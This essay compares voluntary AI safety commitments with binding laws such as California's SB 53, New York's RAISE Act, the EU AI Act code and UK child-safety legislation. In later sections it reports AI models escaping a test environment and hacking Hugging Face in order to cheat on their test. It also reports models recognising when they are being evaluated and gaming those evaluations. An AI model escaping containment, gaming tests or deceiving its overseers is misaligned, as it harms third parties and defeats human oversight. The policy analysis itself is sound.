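The AI industry had already made its own promises on child safety. In April 2024 Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI signed principles that two American nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, had drawn up to prevent AI-generated child abuse material. The companies promised to keep such material out of their training data, test whether their models could produce it, host models responsibly, and report on their progress. As with the social networks' promises in 2009, no regulator could enforce these.

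| Promise in 2024 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test models for abuse imagery | The UK has legislated to protect authorised testers from prosecution, but requires no one to test |
| Take care over hosted models | The UK has created an offence of supplying models made for abuse imagery, with protection for hosts that remove them promptly |
| Stop products from producing abuse imagery | The EU has banned such uses of AI since 2 December 2026, and the UK is consulting on duties for chatbots |
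| Publish progress reports | The UK offence and testing defence contain no equivalent |

The promise to test was hard to keep, because a developer that checked whether its model could produce child abuse images risked committing a crime by producing them. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies could not find out when their safeguards had failed. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers create a defence for people they authorise, who could include AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025). The defence also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It makes testing possible, but developers can still decline to test.

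Under the stricter new offence in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a tool designed to create child abuse images faces up to five years in prison. Company directors can also be liable if they consented to the offence. The section, which had not come into force by August 2026, is aimed at offenders who retrain ordinary image models on abuse material. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says mainstream developers are not the target. The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and one web page linked to models of 128 named victims.

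The same Act makes it a crime to supply "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into nude images, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a report, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The European Commission announced that the EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply in December. Legislators added the ban, which also covers AI-generated child abuse material, to the AI Act through an amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Lawmakers agreed more easily on banning these apps, which few people would defend, than on regulating ordinary products.

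### Companion chatbots and the lawsuits

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. Operators must have a published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The extra duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age group, a weakness the law shares with COPPA, the children's privacy act of 1998.

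Bereaved parents had begun suing before the law existed. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. NetChoice, by contrast, had often succeeded in blocking state laws on free-speech grounds. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his death.

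Both companies then changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the second suit, and in January 2026 it began estimating users' ages and applying stricter settings to those who seemed under 18. Character.AI stopped offering under-18s open-ended conversations in November 2025. (It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.) The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced these changes, though both companies also faced pressure from legislators and the press.

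Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that it assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Attorneys general used the threat of litigation to get safety promises from MySpace and Facebook in 2008. A settlement could bind OpenAI to particular settings for teenagers, but its competitors would be free to choose others.

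## Frontier AI commitments and the laws that followed, 2023 to 2026

Seven of the ten companies that signed the child safety principles of April 2024 had already made wider promises about AI to the White House. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies undertook to:

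1. Have insiders and outsiders try to make their models misbehave before release (red-teaming), looking for risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
2. Share information about risks with governments and each other.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy.
4. Reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities.
5. Develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images.
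6. Publish what their models can and cannot do, and the results of safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and privacy.
8. Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies meant to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not cover GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The September text covered any model more powerful than a company's best existing model.

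At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a second set of promises. The number of signatories has since risen to 20, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) lists four main pledges. Companies would assess a model's risks throughout its life, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how their safeguards would keep risks below those thresholds, and have a procedure ready in case a model crossed one. They also pledged to withhold any model whose risks they judged unacceptable.

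Each company carries out the Seoul pledges through a safety framework it writes itself. A framework might set a threshold at the point where a model could help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon, and list the safeguards the company must have before releasing such a model. The company chooses the threshold, the test and the safeguards, so it largely decides what counts as keeping its promise. Social networks had a similar freedom in 2009, when each decided which of the recommended measures suited its service.

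### How far companies kept the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each case separately and agreed on 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

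The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. One passage of the paper gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit 17%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

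These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it didn't disclose it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and that disclosing too much about security could weaken it. But each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

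Some high scores also mean little. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, largely because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. Any constructive step earned credit because the commitment did not define what protecting children involved. The Danish site Arto had benefited from similarly loose wording in 2009.

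The White House had no system for checking whether companies kept their promises. The European principles of 2009 had stronger checks, since each company had to make a public declaration and the European Commission paid for tests. Wang and colleagues recommend similar checks, such as a report from each company six months after signing. These would also help to show whether the commitments changed what companies did, which the scores cannot establish.

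Assessments of the Seoul commitments have also found that companies fell well short. CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. It also cites the nonprofit SaferAI, which rated the risk management of companies with published frameworks and gave the best of them 34%. The exact marks matter less than the shared conclusion, because graders have to decide how much weight to give a vague promise.

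### Companies that rewrote their promises

A company can also lower its own standard. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped a promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It argued that pausing would do little good while competitors carried on.

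This argument is partly right, because a careful company that stops may lose its influence over the technology. But accepting it can let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. A law that binds every developer largely solves this problem, at least within the country that passes it.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS regards this as consistent with the Seoul pledge, but points out that no authority could have compelled the company to do so and that another company might have decided differently.

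### California's law on frameworks

California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then commissioned a group of experts, whose report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, who was behind SB 1047, announced a new version of another bill, SB 53, based on that report (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

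Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. The California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so the law makes the practice mandatory.

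SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the main duties:

- Write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and review it every year.
- Publish the reasons for any material change to the framework within 30 days.
- Publish a report with each new model that summarises its catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part.
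- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally.

SB 53 requires a company to explain in its framework how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards, secures its model weights and uses outside assessors. It does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are adequate. If SB 53 had been in force in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to justify its new clause about competitors, but could still have adopted it.

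Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and failing to follow one's own framework. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.002% for one that takes in $50 billion. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its revenue. A prosecutor might find several violations in one case,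 but a developer that stands to earn billions from a new model is unlikely to delay it because of the fine alone. Publicity and the risk of a lawsuit that exposes internal documents are probably stronger deterrents.

Amendments weakened California's bill before it passed. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies withhold their assessments of internally used models from the public, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators also added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic's support for the bill is less surprising given that the law mostly required companies to do what Anthropic already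 did.

### The first year and the Hugging Face hack

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and the purpose was to cheat on the test they were taking, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

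Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the hack did not meet its threshold for mandatory reporting. This is because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A late amendment had limited several kinds of incident to those that cause harm. Wiener told Pho that California should have kept to the original draft.

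OpenAI confirmed the hack, so the public learned of it anyway. But the amendment made reporting most near misses voluntary, and near misses are the most useful evidence a regulator can get about disasters that have not yet happened.

On 18 November Newsom published proposals for a much stricter system. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main recommendations:

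- The state would set baseline safety standards in place of the companies.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident and have a verified way to shut their models down.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

The legislature would have to pass most of these recommendations. The state already has part of the system it would need. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The shutdown power would bring back, in another form, an idea from the bill he vetoed in 2024.

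### New York, Illinois and the choice between disclosure and standards

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, ended up similar to SB 53. An early version would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models and required outside evaluations, but legislators removed both provisions. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) describes New York's contribution as incident reporting combined with an oversight office. Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the only US law that requires developers to have independent auditors examine their safety practices.

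| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Company discloses whether it used any | Company discloses whether it used any | Required | Required, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
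| Risks covered | Catastrophic only | Catastrophic only | Catastrophic only | Also risks to society and fundamental rights |

Dunne thinks the three states deliberately coordinated, since their laws share definitions and core duties. A developer can hardly run a separate safety programme for Illinois, so the Illinois audit may in effect cover the whole country. CSIS attributes the similarity partly to the same small group of companies, experts and campaigners taking part in most of the negotiations. It also notes that bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions as they advance.

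*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a multi-author Carnegie Endowment report, gives a related defence of SB 53. Governments that act too early may lock in a bad rule, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence for later rules.

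Newsom's November proposals suggest he thinks there is now enough evidence. Ziosi agrees that SB 53 should not be the final step, and wants the government to receive more information about serious incidents. They disagree mainly about timing. A duty to publish is easy to pass because it requires little extra work from careful companies, but for the same reason it does little to change a careless company that is willing to describe its weak safeguards honestly.

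### The EU code and its enforcement

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, but the Commission's AI Office can also designate smaller models. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, after consulting companies and others, that explains how to carry out the duties.

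Signing the code is voluntary. Until formal technical standards exist, a signatory can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while a company that does not sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta declined to sign in July 2025 but is still subject to the AI Act, whereas a network that refused to sign the European principles in 2009 was not bound by them.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

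The code's reporting rules would probably also have covered the Hugging Face hack, because they require companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt.

### Voluntary rules and export controls in Washington

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws, and in December 2025 it created a task force to challenge them in court. Federal safety testing is voluntary for companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before their release. An executive order in June 2026 set up a wider framework under which companies can give the government early access.

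The government also used its binding powers that month, issuing an export control directive on 12 June that barred people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The article argues that the result works like a licence, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

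An AI developer has good reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme when the government can cut off its foreign customers at short notice. British internet providers joined the Internet Watch Foundation under a comparable threat in 1996, but they knew that images of child abuse were illegal. No published standard sets out what would lead the government to use export controls, so an AI developer cannot know in advance how to avoid them.

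US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill on 4 June that would make the states' approach national. Developers would have to report on safety, and federally licensed organisations would verify their practices. The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

### The British plan to make promises binding

In 2024 the British government was drafting a bill to make companies' existing safety commitments legally binding and to turn the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, into a body at arm's length from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute supported making the commitments binding but advised against simply copying them into an Act, because companies had signed several overlapping sets and some pledges were hard to translate into legal requirements. It suggested that Parliament state principles and leave the technical details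 to expert bodies, which could update them.

UK ministers postponed the bill in 2025, and the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Parliament legislated on AI in April 2026, but the Crime and Policing Act covered abuse images, "nudification" tools and illegal content from chatbots, and left the Seoul commitments voluntary. Although the UK hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, it was slower to legislate on frontier models than California, New York or Illinois.

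### Safe harbours and company-written rules

The EU code is the closest equivalent of section 49 of the UK's Online Safety Act, under which a company that follows Ofcom's codes counts as meeting its duty. The EU code offers weaker protection, because signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance but have no guarantee that the Commission will agree they have complied. That leaves the Commission freer to ask for more when a model proves riskier than the code's drafters expected. It also gives companies less certainty, so fewer might sign if the code became much stricter.

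SB 53 has no such safe harbour for a company's safety measures, and there is little need for one because each company writes its own standard. Australia also let industry write rules, but its eSafety Commissioner could refuse a weak draft and replace it. In California, nobody has to approve a company's framework. A developer that promises outside testing before every release can break the law by skipping a test, but it is much harder to show a violation if the developer promised only to "consider" outside testing.

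Like SB 53, the UK Children's Code holds companies to their own published policies, but its other 14 standards apply whatever a company promises. SB 53 has fewer such standards, though it requires companies to publish each change to their policies, so the public can see if they weaken them. Newsom's proposal for state-set standards would add the minimum that SB 53 lacks.

### Risk assessments that a court may see as speech

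The Online Safety Act and SB 53 both require companies to assess the risks of their own products, and both depend on the companies' honesty. Ofcom can demand a full assessment and has already made providers revise theirs. California receives only summaries about models in internal use. The public sees a summary for each new model, from which the company can remove trade secrets or security details. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but protects those made reasonably and in good faith.

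An American developer might also object on free speech grounds. The Ninth Circuit blocked the risk assessments in California's children's code because companies had to give an opinion on which content was harmful. SB 53 also requires an opinion, since a company has to judge whether its model could contribute to mass casualties. But the state would have a better answer this time, because the judges had objected that companies would have to censor lawful material for children, whereas SB 53 mostly concerns weapons, crimes and loss of control. It also excludes information already publicly available in a similar form.

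### Outside testing

In 2009 a tester could open an account to check whether a social network protected an 11-year-old. The public can also test a released AI model by typing questions, but cannot see its weights, the versions in use inside the company or the tests the company chose not to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers. Many important details are rightly confidential, so auditors need secure access to them and should publish conclusions that others can rely on.

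Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells auditors to audits that could rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet technically feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover the whole organisation, since a model can cause harm before its release. In the Hugging Face hack, for example, OpenAI's models escaped during testing, so a check limited to products on sale might have missed the risk.

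The certification bodies under COPPA, the American children's privacy law, show what can go wrong when companies pay the organisations that check them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between industry and audit jobs, and answer to a body that can withdraw their accreditation. Illinois will be an early test of mandatory audits. The EU code excuses developers from external evaluation if their model is similar to one already considered safe or if they cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exception may apply often while there are so few evaluators.

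Developers can also discourage unofficial testing. Wang and colleagues found that eight of the 16 companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and they cite other studies suggesting that researchers fear legal action. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith. Australia's digital duty of care bill included a similar protection for researchers who use false accounts to test platforms.

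### Regulators with few staff

The EU unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 staff, according to Stan. That may be enough, since it supervises a handful of developers while Ofcom is responsible for thousands of services. But each developer employs far more people who understand its models, and the systems the unit examines change within months. California assigned incident reports to its emergency agency, which had never regulated AI, and left lawsuits to the attorney general.

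Governments also compete with AI companies for experts. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and another OpenAI. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute noted that Britain had given existing regulators £10 million to build their AI skills, compared with £400 million for the AI Safety Institute up to 2030. The AI Safety Institute could test models but had no power to regulate them.

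A regulator also needs a remedy that works in time. Ofcom has to ask a court before it can cut off a service, and its cases against pornography sites have taken months. Under Newsom's plan, the state itself could order an immediate shutdown. This would be much faster, but it would also let one government decide whether millions of people could keep using a product, so the definition of an emergency would matter a lot.

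### Where the comparison breaks down

Only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier models. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI and found only three models above the computing threshold in California's SB 53, all from xAI or OpenAI. This is probably an undercount, because companies seldom disclose how much computing they used and SB 53 also counts computing for later modifications. A regulator can get to know so few companies well, and doesn't have to chase dozens of anonymous website owners as Ofcom does. But California's emergency office is to publish anonymised, aggregated incident reports, according to the California Legislature, and with so few developers readers may be able to guess which company was involved.

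Ofcom can survey children before and after a rule takes effect, and it chooses measures largely on evidence that they work. A frontier AI regulator cannot measure rare, severe harms such as mass-casualty attacks this way, and it should act before they happen, so it has to rely on tests, near misses and expert judgement. Fines also deter less when a disaster could bankrupt the company anyway. Together, these problems are the strongest reason to check safeguards before release, which the children's codes mostly don't require.

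The rule that a child's profile should start as private made sense in 2009 and still does, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. SB 53 requires only a yearly review of each framework, although a new model triggers a new report. Its computing threshold could also become outdated if models trained with less computing power become as capable as those above it. From 2027 a state department will review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

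An AI model may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave differently, whereas Snapchat cannot tell that a particular 14-year-old's account belongs to a researcher if the researcher is careful. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure works when a company is withholding information but is much less effective when the system can game its own evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

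Rost compared and rated six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The ratings are one person's judgement. The most capable systems also had some of the weakest institutions, and Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot separate the effect of capability from that of weak institutions. Better institutions might achieve more than the pattern suggests. But an inspector with full access to a model's weights could still be misled by its behaviour, a problem that evaluators of social networks never had.

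### The case for avoiding online safety's path

In 2023, when the Online Safety Act was about to receive Royal Assent, Dom Hallas warned against repeating the history of online safety law with AI. Hallas ran the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for British technology start-ups. In *AI rules cannot mimic the chaos*, he compared the Act to the Dangerous Dogs Act, a 1991 British law that became a byword for hasty legislation. His first complaint was that once a bill is called "online safety", every group wants its own concern in it. He expected the same of a bill about AI, which is not one technology.

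He also argued that a law cannot remove "harmful" material until people agree on what is harmful. He said politicians had denied conflicts such as the one between encryption and child protection, and that Parliament had given regulators and police too little money. In his view, the Children's Code had changed large companies' policies, confused small companies and led to little enforcement.

Much of this was fair. Parliament spent years arguing over legal but harmful content, and small firms had struggled with the meaning of "likely to be accessed by children". His judgement on enforcement now looks weaker, since Ofcom has fined 11 providers and most of the pornography services it investigated have added age checks or left. The Act's breadth also doesn't fully explain its slow start, because ministers had abandoned the much narrower age-check law of 2017 after more than two years of preparation.

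The frontier AI laws avoid some of the faults Hallas described. They apply to a few large companies, so start-ups have little to fear from them, and the American ones define catastrophe by numbers of casualties and dollars. But the Hugging Face hack showed that legislators had defined harm so narrowly that a model could break into another company's systems without anyone having to report it to the state.
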